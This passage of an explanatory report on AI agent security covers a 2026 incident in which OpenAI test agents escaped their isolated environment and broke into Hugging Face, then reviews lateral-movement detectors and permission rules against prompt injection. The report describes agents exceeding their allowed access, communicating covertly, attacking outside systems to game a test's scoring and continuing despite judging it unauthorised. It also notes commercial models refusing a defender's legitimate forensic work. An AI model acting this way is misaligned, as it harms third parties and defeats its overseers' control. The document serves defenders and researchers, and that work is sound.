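| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity takes the package service offline; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack outside services, chiefly Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
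| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they make the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, and outside investigators publish theirs |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its new safeguards |

The dates of the attack come from *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a shorter duration, about two and a half days. That figure probably covers only the time the agents spent in Hugging Face's own systems, around the weekend of 11 and 12 July. The agents had been searching other services since 9 July.

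### What the agents reached

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The agents entered several of the company's internal computer clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

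Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. The second finding is stronger, because a company with incomplete records may find no evidence of tampering even if it happened. It also rules out what could have been the worst outcome, since altered software would have spread the damage to everyone who installed it, as the altered release did at Cline. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

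OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used two of these accounts to store data or support the attack, and only read the other two. Hugging Face later clarified that the agents had entered an unsecured application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, after early reports had named Modal itself as a victim. Modal's own infrastructure was intact.

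Between 13 and 19 July, the agents also attacked OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI said this did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines, but only OpenAI could stop the test that was running them, and for most of that week OpenAI did not know it needed to.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's security software uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its telemetry. The company says it discovered the intrusion by correlating several signals. In a hypothetical case, a processing machine may run an unfamiliar program because a customer uploaded an odd dataset, and a service's credential may appear somewhere new because of maintenance. Neither event deserves much attention alone, but staff should look if both happen on the same machine within an hour.

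The investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. Forlini reports 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face gave the full log to AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face said this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

Hugging Face's first attempt at this analysis failed because the commercial models it tried, which were Anthropic's, refused much of the work. The investigators had to submit large amounts of genuine attack material, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to choose and vet such a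 model before they need one. The advice suits Hugging Face commercially, since its business depends on open models, but defenders do need to know before an intrusion whether their tools will help.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had touched and, unlike Cline, began replacing others as a precaution.

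Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, when alerts had presumably been slower to reach staff. The company reported the incident to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists.

### Harm without a hostile aim

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents these were. It referred to an "attacker" who might have used either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted model. In both cases, it assumed that somebody had wanted the intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI explained that the agents had come from its own test.

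METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI published a similar account the same day. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they had read that the scoring also checked whether an agent had found the answer in the intended way, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test lacked that check, so the agents could not have improved their scores.

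Security planning often starts by asking who might want to attack a company and what they would gain. Few companies in Hugging Face's position would have considered another company's test a threat. The incident is strong evidence that agents can carry out a serious intrusion even when neither they nor the people running them intend harm, and the company they break into still has to fix its security afterwards.

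The intrusion is weaker evidence about agents with ordinary jobs, because OpenAI had instructed these agents to attack software and had removed safeguards that might have restrained them. OpenAI later found in an experiment that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. However, the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list had an ordinary job and still overstepped, with much less damage.

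A lack of hostility also doesn't mean that the agents were unaware of what they were doing. Records that OpenAI released in August show that some agents described the attack on Hugging Face as arguably unauthorised in their written reasoning and then continued, while others declined to take part. Forlini's article suggested in July that the AI did not know it was hacking, but that is now hard to maintain for all of the agents. Those that continued had no evident wish to hurt Hugging Face, but they put too little weight on having its permission.

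The agents' aim probably limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it requested only a simulation. A criminal with the same access might have deleted data or demanded a ransom. But defenders cannot count on such restraint, because they may not know who or what is behind an intrusion while it is happening. Hugging Face had to treat every exposed credential as stolen, whatever the agents had wanted it for.

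Knowing the motive is more useful to the developer, because it suggests what to change in the test and in training. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent that stops at an impossible task has less reason to test the limits on its access, but least privilege would still be needed if this training failed.

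### What OpenAI could have foreseen

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state is suing under consumer protection and public nuisance law, and wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it considers dangerous.

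The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls.

OpenAI's account supports part of this. One of its teams had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the package service's failure in early July did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. They repaired the service and let testing resume. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The company had the relevant information before the attack, as Okta did when two customers reported trouble after uploading browser recordings.

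As a matter of common sense, California has the better argument, because OpenAI could have expected that models being tested for their ability to exploit software might find some flaw in the one service they could reach. In OpenAI's favour, it had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that were unknown at the time. The court has not decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

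The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is alarming, but only incidents before July bear on whether the intrusion was foreseeable, and their severity matters too. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face intrusion. It disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and began introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

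OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it doesn't help OpenAI on foreseeability, because if every major lab knew of the problem, OpenAI had more reason to prepare for it.

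### The new safeguards

By late August, OpenAI was building more isolated test environments, with controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during tests and training that involve tools. It already used such monitoring elsewhere but had not applied it to the tests in this incident. Staff must pause the work after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

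OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, the company had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate does not show how well the monitoring would detect a different kind of incident.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for the stages of research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

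If the agents' 17,600 actions in July were spread over four or five days, they averaged roughly 150 to 180 an hour. At that rate, the agents would take one or two more actions in 35 seconds, but 75 to 90 in the half hour that staff have to assess a severe alert. The time taken to decide to stop the agents could therefore matter much more than the speed of the switch. An automatic stop avoids that delay, provided the monitoring detects the problem.

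OpenAI has also begun using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed these changes to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. The first repairs were not sufficient, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model again gained limited internet access.

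### What remains disputed or undisclosed

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the intrusion. In July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. In August it added that an alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. California's complaint says that Hugging Face informed OpenAI, and attributes this claim to OpenAI itself. Either way, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems and announced it before OpenAI recognised that its models were involved.

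OpenAI's description of the models has also changed. Its first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". In August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that was comparable in scale to Sol and never intended for release. But agents using Sol, which was already public, also reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data. OpenAI has restricted the research model, which addresses the main source of the attack but not Sol's part in it.

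The largest gap in the public record concerns the other incidents. California says OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all of them and supplied mostly public material, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages. That account is hard to reconcile with Pusateri's statement that the company had engaged constructively. The public has detailed reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, but no complete list of the more than 80 losses of control showing when each one happened, which systems the agents reached and who noticed.

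## Detecting movement between accounts in login records

Hugging Face's security software detected OpenAI's agents by combining several weak signals. Many organisations could try something similar with their login records, since most operating systems record logins by default and an intruder who moves between accounts usually leaves entries in those records. But employees and ordinary software leave millions of similar entries, and somebody has to investigate whatever the software flags.

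*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) is a good test of whether defenders can detect movement between accounts without too many false alarms. Using login records from the file storage company Dropbox, its detector found 94.5% of the test attacks while raising about nine false alarms a day.

### How Hopper judges a path

Hopper represents a company's logins as a graph. Each machine is a point, and each login is an arrow from the machine where it started to the machine that accepted it. Each arrow is labeled with the time and the account name.

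Suppose an intruder controls Alice's laptop. They use her account to log in to a shared server, obtain the credentials of an administrator called Bob there, and use those to log in to a sensitive server. The last entry in the log shows only that Bob's account logged in to a machine Bob is allowed to use. Hopper works backwards from that entry:

1. It finds earlier logins that arrived at the shared server within the previous 24 hours, the longest a session could last at Dropbox, and joins them to the last one to form a path.
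2. It identifies the first user. This path began on Alice's laptop, so Hopper attributes all of it to Alice.
3. It checks whether the account changed along the way, as it did here from Alice's to Bob's.
4. It checks whether the path reached a machine that the first user had no right to use. Hopper estimates this from history, by looking for any visit by Alice to that machine in about the past month.

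Hopper raises an alert only if the account changed and the machine was new to the first user. Ordinary work rarely meets both conditions, because people mostly use their own accounts on machines they need for their jobs.

Sometimes the log doesn't show clearly who made a login. If Bob had also logged in to the shared server that day, the last login might be his. In such cases, Hopper scores how unusual the path is on three measures: the rarest login before the possible change of account, the rarest login from that point on, and how often anyone has moved between the first and last machines. For each measure, it calculates the share of past paths that were more common, then multiplies the three shares. A path rarer than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths on the three measures would score 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92.

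The company decides how many of these ambiguous cases its staff can review each day. In Dropbox's test the number was five, so Hopper raised an alert when a path scored at least as high as one of the 150 most suspicious paths of the previous 30 days.

### The test at Dropbox

The records covered 784 million successful logins between 2,327 machines from January 2019 to April 2020. Most either gave nobody meaningful access to a machine (print jobs, for example) or came from routine automation that Dropbox's security staff had reviewed. Removing them left 3.5 million logins. The researchers used the first two months as history and tested Hopper on the remaining 396 days.

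Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in that period, so the test needed artificial attacks. Dropbox's red team, which imitates intruders with the company's permission, carried out one. The researchers simulated another 326, starting from 50 randomly chosen employees. Some simulated attacks were designed to reach as many machines as possible, as ransomware does. Others were designed to reach any machine the initial victim could not use, or a particularly valuable server.

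Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, including the red team's, and raised 3,560 false alarms. An attack counted as detected if Hopper flagged any part of it, which is fair because investigators can trace the rest from the flagged part.

The red team's attack is the more convincing test because the researchers fixed Hopper's design before they examined the attack, but it is only one attack. The researchers drew on public reports of real breaches for the simulated attacks, but they designed both those attacks and the detector, so 94.5% may be too high for intruders who behave differently.

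### Why a tiny error rate produces many alerts

Hopper's false alarms were 0.12% of the 2,941,173 logins left in the test period after filtering. The company averaged about 7,400 such logins a day, so this rate meant about nine false alarms a day. The table compares Hopper with an earlier detector that judged each login separately and was set to find the same 309 attacks. The last row applies Hopper's rate to all 713.6 million logins before filtering, and the staff time assumes 15 minutes per alert.

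| | Logins a day | Share wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7,427 | 0.12% | 9 | 2¼ hours |
| Earlier detector | 7,427 | 0.95% | 71 | 18 hours |
| Hopper's rate without filtering (illustration) | 1.8 million | 0.12% | 2,180 | 545 hours |

One person could handle Hopper's alerts in part of a working day. The earlier detector would occupy more than two people full time, and the unfiltered version would need about 70.

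Real attacks are also rare. If Dropbox suffered one a year, Hopper would have a 94.5% chance of catching it but would also raise about 3,280 false alarms that year, so roughly one alert in 3,500 would be genuine. This is known as the base-rate problem. When the event a detector looks for is rare enough, nearly all alerts are false even if the detector seldom makes a mistake.

Catching every attack would improve those odds only slightly, to about one in 3,300, whereas halving the false alarms would double them. Staff who have dismissed thousands of harmless alerts may well dismiss a real one too, as Target's security team may have done in 2013.

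Judging whole login paths reduces false alarms because unusual logins are common. Employees return from long holidays, or repair machines they rarely touch when they are on call. Even after filtering, a detector that flagged every login without a recent precedent would have raised more than 24,000 alerts at Dropbox over the 15 months. Hopper ignores Alice's first visit to an unfamiliar server if she uses her own account throughout. It can also flag a login by Bob's account that looks normal on its own, because the path began on Alice's laptop.

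The earlier detector lacked this context. When Ho and colleagues set it to raise about as many false alarms as Hopper, it found only 156 of the 327 attacks.

### A stricter test of later detectors

Designers' own tests have overstated how well other detectors perform. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, retested three widely cited detectors, not including Hopper, on records from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Of the 369.6 million events, 702 were malicious, or about one in 526,000.

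The best detector scored about 98% on one common measure, the chance that it ranks a random malicious login as more suspicious than a random harmless one. But its average precision, which is the share of flagged logins that are malicious, averaged over stricter and looser settings, was 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. That is far better than picking logins at random, but far too low for a security team to use. The detector's designers had reported an average precision of 32%.

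The gap exists mainly because earlier researchers left many harmless logins out of their tests. One team removed a random selection of users whose accounts the attackers never took over. A real defender cannot do this, because it requires knowing in advance which accounts are safe.

Hopper's filtering is easier to defend because a company could apply its rules in daily use, without knowing whom an intruder has attacked. Its 0.12% rate is still not comparable with rates from unfiltered records. Larroche, who works for France's national cybersecurity agency, concludes that detecting lateral movement "remains an open problem".

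### Removing connections before anyone uses them

Dropbox had tried to give employees only the access they needed, which helped Hopper detect login paths that went beyond a user's intended access. Ho and colleagues write that an organisation where many people have powerful accounts would probably gain more from tightening permissions than from any detector.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes a system that Microsoft researchers designed to find the permissions worth removing. They studied one large, unnamed organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, using records from eight and a half days in March 2007. They worried about a snowballing attack, in which an intruder takes over one machine, uses the accounts of whoever is logged in there to take over others, and repeats the process.

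Heat-ray's graph includes accounts and groups of accounts as well as machines, and an arrow from one to another means that the first can control the second. Arrows run from each machine to the accounts logged in on it, from each account to the groups it belongs to, and from accounts and groups to the machines they administer. Following the arrows answers Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara for an entire organisation. Of 1,000 machines chosen at random from those in use, 981 could each have led an intruder to more than 1,000 others.

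Heat-ray looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. It estimates the benefit of removing an arrow by counting how many of the shortest routes between machines cross it. In a hypothetical network where a group of 2,000 accounts administers 500 machines, removing the group's rights removes up to a million connections between an account and a machine (2,000 × 500), while removing one person's rights to one machine removes only one.

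Some of those rights are necessary, so Heat-ray must also estimate how much disruption each removal would cause. It proposes changes, an administrator accepts or rejects them, and Heat-ray uses the answers to adjust its estimates for similar connections. In the test, it made 9,000 proposals over ten rounds, and the reviewers accepted 1,745 of them.

| Stage | Machines, out of 1,000, that could lead to more than 1,000 others |
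|---|---|
| Before any changes | 981 |
| After one round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| After ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |
| After simple rules aimed at large groups and powerful accounts | more than 240 |

The first round accounted for much of the improvement with only 78 changes. Nine removed administrator rights from oversized groups, and 69 concerned automated scripts that logged in to many machines with powerful accounts. An AI agent that used such an account this way would create the same kind of danger. Later rounds mostly restricted where powerful administrators could log in.

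The ten rounds took less than three hours, including nearly half an hour of waiting for the software, which left the reviewers about one second to consider each proposal. They could work so quickly because they followed simple guidelines agreed with the organisation's administrators, and because many proposals covered whole groups of similar connections. Carrying out the changes would take much longer, since somebody has to consult the people affected. The reduction from 981 to 41 was calculated on the graph and has not been tested against an intruder.

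Heat-ray largely avoids the base-rate problem because it doesn't have to recognise an attack. Removing an unnecessary right helps whether or not anyone tries to misuse it. But organisations keep granting new rights, so they have to repeat the analysis. SpecterOps (2025), one of the companies that now sell this kind of analysis, recommends using graphs to find out why dangerous paths arise as well as to close them.

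### Whether AI can read the alerts

With cheap, reliable software for investigating alerts, a company could handle many more of them. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that AI agents could make it routine to review unusual behaviour across a whole organisation, which currently produces far more false alarms than analysts can check.

Tests of language models give this idea mixed support. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on security logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. The models often mistook harmless activity for attacks, especially when there was a lot of it, and on average did worst at finding lateral movement. On one set of 145 harmless log excerpts, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

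Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a newer model, Gemini 4, in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Computing cost less than $0.0003 per million events, so the real limit was analysts' attention. He measured the share of attacks each method found while raising at most ten false alarms a day. Linking signals across a graph of people, devices and services raised the share found from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several systems, which supports Hopper's approach. But in a company ten times larger, the share of attacks found within the same limit was only half as large.

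When Canale let a language model dismiss alerts freely, the model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31–44% of the real attacks. A complete system worked better when fixed rules decided in advance which alerts Gemini 4 could dismiss, keeping 61% of the attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. These results are best cases, because the simulated company recorded every layer of its systems, whereas Okta's investigators first searched only part of their logs. The methods found far less in the real Los Alamos records.

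### Logins by AI agents

No published study appears to have measured how well a detector like Hopper works on logins by AI agents. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), which used agents to simulate attacks for defensive practice, lists their visibility in ordinary security logs as a topic for future research.

Hopper's results may not apply to AI agents, because its designers assumed an intruder who moves by hand. They could set aside routine automation because about 30 regular connections accounted for more than 16 million logins, and the accounts involved had few rights. An AI agent is also automated, but may have broad rights and choose different steps each time. It may also work for many people in a day, so a change of account is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

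Agents could also add many logins. If a company of Dropbox's size ran 1,000 agents that each logged in 100 times a day, it would have 100,000 more logins to check each day. At Hopper's rate of 0.12%, these would produce about 120 extra false alarms a day, compared with nine now. The rate for agents might be higher or lower. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) suggests that agents may be more predictable than people in some respects, because they work towards set objectives within set limits. This seems plausible for an agent that only files invoices, but less so for one that handles whatever its user asks.

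Microsoft has begun to monitor agents separately. Its login service establishes what is normal for each agent, then flags any agent that uses unfamiliar resources or suddenly signs in much more often. According to Microsoft, an agent can sign in without a person present, so the service lacks some of the evidence it uses to judge human logins, such as device and location. An agent's history therefore matters more, but a new agent has little history, and a new task can legitimately change an agent's behavior.

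Behaviour alone may not be enough to tell an agent from other software. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to find unapproved agents on a workstation by monitoring running programs instead of login records. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every ordinary program that acted like an agent. Their own detector, which also considered which outside service a program contacted, flagged none of these programs and found every test agent in most runs. The test, with 12 artificial agents on one machine, is too small to predict results across a company, but it suggests that defenders need reliable records of which program is acting. To apply Hopper's method to an agent's logins, defenders would also need to know whom the agent was working for, because the method compares where a path ends with what the first user was allowed to reach.

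## Permission rules for AI agents

Software can also apply rules based on whom an agent is working for, and block an action before the agent carries it out. These rules limit what the agent can do regardless of what it has read, so they work even if nobody recognises a malicious ticket or invitation.

### The confused deputy as a formal condition

Siu and colleagues turn the case of the employee who asks for colleagues' salaries into a precise condition. Suppose that at step t an agent takes an action that reaches some resource. The agent is a confused deputy if

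(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R, where s_user ∈ S_auth,t

The symbols mean the following:

- s_user is the person who set the task, s_agent is the agent, and s_target is the resource that the action reaches.
- R is the list of permissions, written as pairs. If the pair (x, y) is in R, then x may access or influence y.
- S_auth,t is the set of users and system processes that are logged in at step t.
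- ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in".

In words, a logged-in user has no right to a resource, the agent does, and the agent uses its right for the user.

In this hypothetical example, a company's help-desk agent serves two employees, Dana in sales and Marcus in payroll. There are three resources, and "yes" means R contains the pair.

| | Ticket queue | Salary records | Login settings |
|---|---|---|---|
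| Dana | Yes | No | No |
| Marcus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help-desk agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The condition holds for three of the six combinations of employee and resource. When Dana asks for the salary records, (Dana, salary records) is not in R but (agent, salary records) is, so an agent that gives her the records is a confused deputy. When Marcus asks for them, the agent may answer because (Marcus, salary records) is in R. The other two confused-deputy cases are Dana or Marcus asking for a change to the login settings. The company can prevent all three by letting the agent use a resource for someone only if both the agent and that person have a right to it.

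This rule also stops the agent from resetting Dana's password when Dana asks, a routine help desk task, because the table treats everyone's login settings as one resource. If the company makes each employee's settings a separate resource and gives each employee a right to their own, the agent can reset Dana's password when Dana asks but not when Marcus does.

Even with finer divisions, the condition rules out some harmless requests. Suppose Dana asks whether her pay grade entitles her to a company phone. The agent could look up the grade and answer yes or no without revealing a salary. The condition would still count the agent as a confused deputy, because it depends on what the agent accesses rather than what Dana learns. To allow the request, the company would have to build a separate function that returns only whether she is entitled to a phone.

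The condition also misses a harmful case. Marcus asks for a summary of the day's tickets, and text in one of Dana's tickets leads the agent to send her the salary records. The condition doesn't hold because the agent is working for Marcus, who has a right to those records. Siu and colleagues cover this case with a separate requirement, data isolation, under which R must permit information to pass from its source to its destination. R doesn't permit salary records to pass to Dana, so sending them to her violates this requirement.

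Enforcing data isolation is harder than looking up a permission, because software has to trace where each piece of information came from. For some of Siu and colleagues' other requirements, it must also establish which text the agent was following when it acted, and nobody can read that directly from a neural network. The researchers present the functions that would supply these answers as ideals that real systems can only approximate.

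Siu and colleagues' combined definition of a secure action also has a gap. It requires that the task is allowed, that the action serves the task, that the instructions came from someone logged in, and that information flows only where R permits. But it waives the requirement about who gave the instructions whenever the action serves the task. Every secure action must serve the task anyway, so that requirement has no effect. In the paper's example, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose, but the waiver lets the instruction through.

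### Rules that the model cannot change

On many computers, a file's owner decides who else may open it. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets the rules, the system enforces them on everyone, and ordinary users and programs cannot alter them. For an AI agent, this means placing software between the model and its tools. The model can request that an email be sent, but the software sends it only if the rules allow it. Text planted in a ticket may change the model's requests but can't change those rules.

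Ji and colleagues built a system of this kind, called SEAgent. It keeps a graph of each request, in which the points are users, agents, tools and databases, and the arrows show information passing between them. Somebody labels every tool in advance on five matters:

- whether it acts on local, external or physical things
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive its effects are
- whether its output comes from a trusted source
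- whether its output is personal

Agents and databases get simpler labels.

A rule consists of a path through the graph, a condition on the labels along it, and a decision to allow the action, refuse it or ask the user. Ji and colleagues used four rules in their tests:

- Unchecked material from outside may not lead to a change of moderate or high sensitivity.
- Highly sensitive personal data may not flow to the email tool.
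- Unchecked database content may not lead to the use of any tool above low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent may not use such a tool either, even by asking a trusted agent to do it.

SEAgent checks its rules from most specific to least specific and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the action. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it would refuse the action instead. The difference matters when a company connects a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it.

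The test rules would block some legitimate work in a real company. If a help-desk agent reads tickets from the public, the rule on outside material would block every password reset that begins with a ticket, including genuine requests. The email rule would stop a payroll agent from sending employees their own payslips. A company could have SEAgent ask a person in these cases instead, but it would need staff to answer each request.

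### Attacks blocked and work completed

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier design that keeps tools apart and relies on a language model to plan the work. They tested attacks on two public collections of simulated cases, InjecAgent (80 tools) and AgentDojo (74 tools). They tested ordinary work on API-Bank (214 tasks and 52 tools), rewriting each task as a single request.

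| | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Correct tool use, tasks with one tool | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool use, two tools | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool use, three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged, one tool | – | 5.26% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged, two tools | – | 18.31% | 0% |
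| Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged, three or more tools | – | 5.88% | 5.13% |
| Average time, one tool | 10.80 s | 21.98 s | 9.00 s |
| Average time, two tools | 10.43 s | 34.08 s | 11.16 s |
| Average time, three or more tools | 15.54 s | 64.42 s | 12.79 s |

No InjecAgent attack succeeded against SEAgent either. The unprotected agent was most vulnerable to the InjecAgent attacks that put harmful text in a database it consulted. Up to 80% of those attacks succeeded against it, and up to 55% succeeded against IsolateGPT.

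The zeros are good evidence that the rules work when the labels are right. They are weaker evidence of what a company would achieve, because Ji and colleagues wrote the four rules knowing which kinds of attack the rules would face, and people checked and corrected the labels. The researchers had no large collection of confused deputy attacks, so they worked through one case. SEAgent blocked an unverified browsing agent's attempt to get a trusted agent to unlock a front door.

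IsolateGPT's results give some support to the objection that safety rules make agents less useful. On two-tool tasks, it was correct less than half as often as the unprotected agent. SEAgent did much better. It scored eight points below the unprotected agent on those tasks but wrongly flagged none of them, so its rules probably did not cause the drop. Its higher scores elsewhere are no more meaningful, since rules that only block actions have no obvious way to make an agent more accurate. Differences of this size may just be variation between runs.

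SEAgent raised two false alarms, both when the agent tried to record health data or book an appointment after looking something up on Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would have let both tasks through. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would also let a stranger's text lead to a sensitive action.

Checking the rules takes almost no time, but SEAgent's memory component is slower. In another test, which measured overhead without enforcing any rules, the checks took less than 0.006 seconds on average. After each request, SEAgent clears the agent's working material so that an old web search doesn't taint an unrelated task. The memory component then brings back whatever the next request needs, along with a record of where it came from. With this component switched on, a one-tool task took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83, and average correctness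 fell from 73% to 68%. On two-tool tasks, correctness fell from 74% to 50%. Ji and colleagues attribute the extra time largely to the short conversations in API-Bank, where the memory component's fixed overhead is a large share of the total time.

Three of the four rules match only when there is an untrusted source on the path, and the fourth matches only when sensitive personal data goes to the email tool. An agent that oversteps on its own, like the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, may have read nothing untrusted and emailed no such data. In that case, none of the rules would match, and SEAgent would allow the action.

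### Access to a tool and permission for a request

Permission for an agent to use a tool doesn't establish that the person making a request is entitled to that specific action. For example, a support agent may need a refund tool, but that doesn't mean it should send $900 to the account named in a message. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three frameworks for building agents. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default, none checks the specific values in each request against a fixed rule and refuses the request if the check fails.

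The frameworks leave that check to the developer, and Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a vulnerability. But a developer could easily assume that the framework does the check. Frameworks commonly check that an account number has the right form, but not whether money should go to that account. Similarly, Meta's account recovery did not check whether an email address belonged to the account.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each request in several ways. The tool and any restricted values, such as the receiving account, must be on approved lists. A payment amount must be a real number no larger than a set limit. An action that could do harm if repeated must carry a key that identifies it, so that the agent can't pay the same refund twice. ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error, so it follows the fail-safe principle that SEAgent departs from.

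ScopeGate also checks the account number in a request against the same list whether a bad request results from a stranger's email, a tampered model or the agent's own misjudgement. A rule like this could have stopped the gym assistant. The rule depends on the lists being right for the person asking, because the published procedure compares values with lists that the operator wrote and does not look up the user. At the invented help desk, the company would have to load a list for each conversation, so that Dana's list contained only Dana's login.

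The tests were small. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. An AI attacker that could read the reasons for each refusal then had 40 tries, of which 29 were unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate refused all 29. It also accepted all ten ordinary requests, but a system that wrongly refused a quarter of such requests would still have about a 6% chance of accepting ten in a row (0.75¹⁰), so how often ScopeGate wrongly refuses ordinary requests remains largely unmeasured. Mellafe Zuvic designed both ScopeGate and the tests, though he reports that the tests exposed a fault in an earlier version, which he fixed.

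He also reports that in a closed test, where no money moved, 12 cheaper models attempted a forbidden action 60% of the time on average when planted text presented it as necessary for the user's task. The average for 15 leading models was 19%. He expects companies to run cheaper models for high-volume work such as customer support. If he is right, the check outside the model matters most where agents handle the most requests.

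### NIST's project and the problem of open-ended tasks

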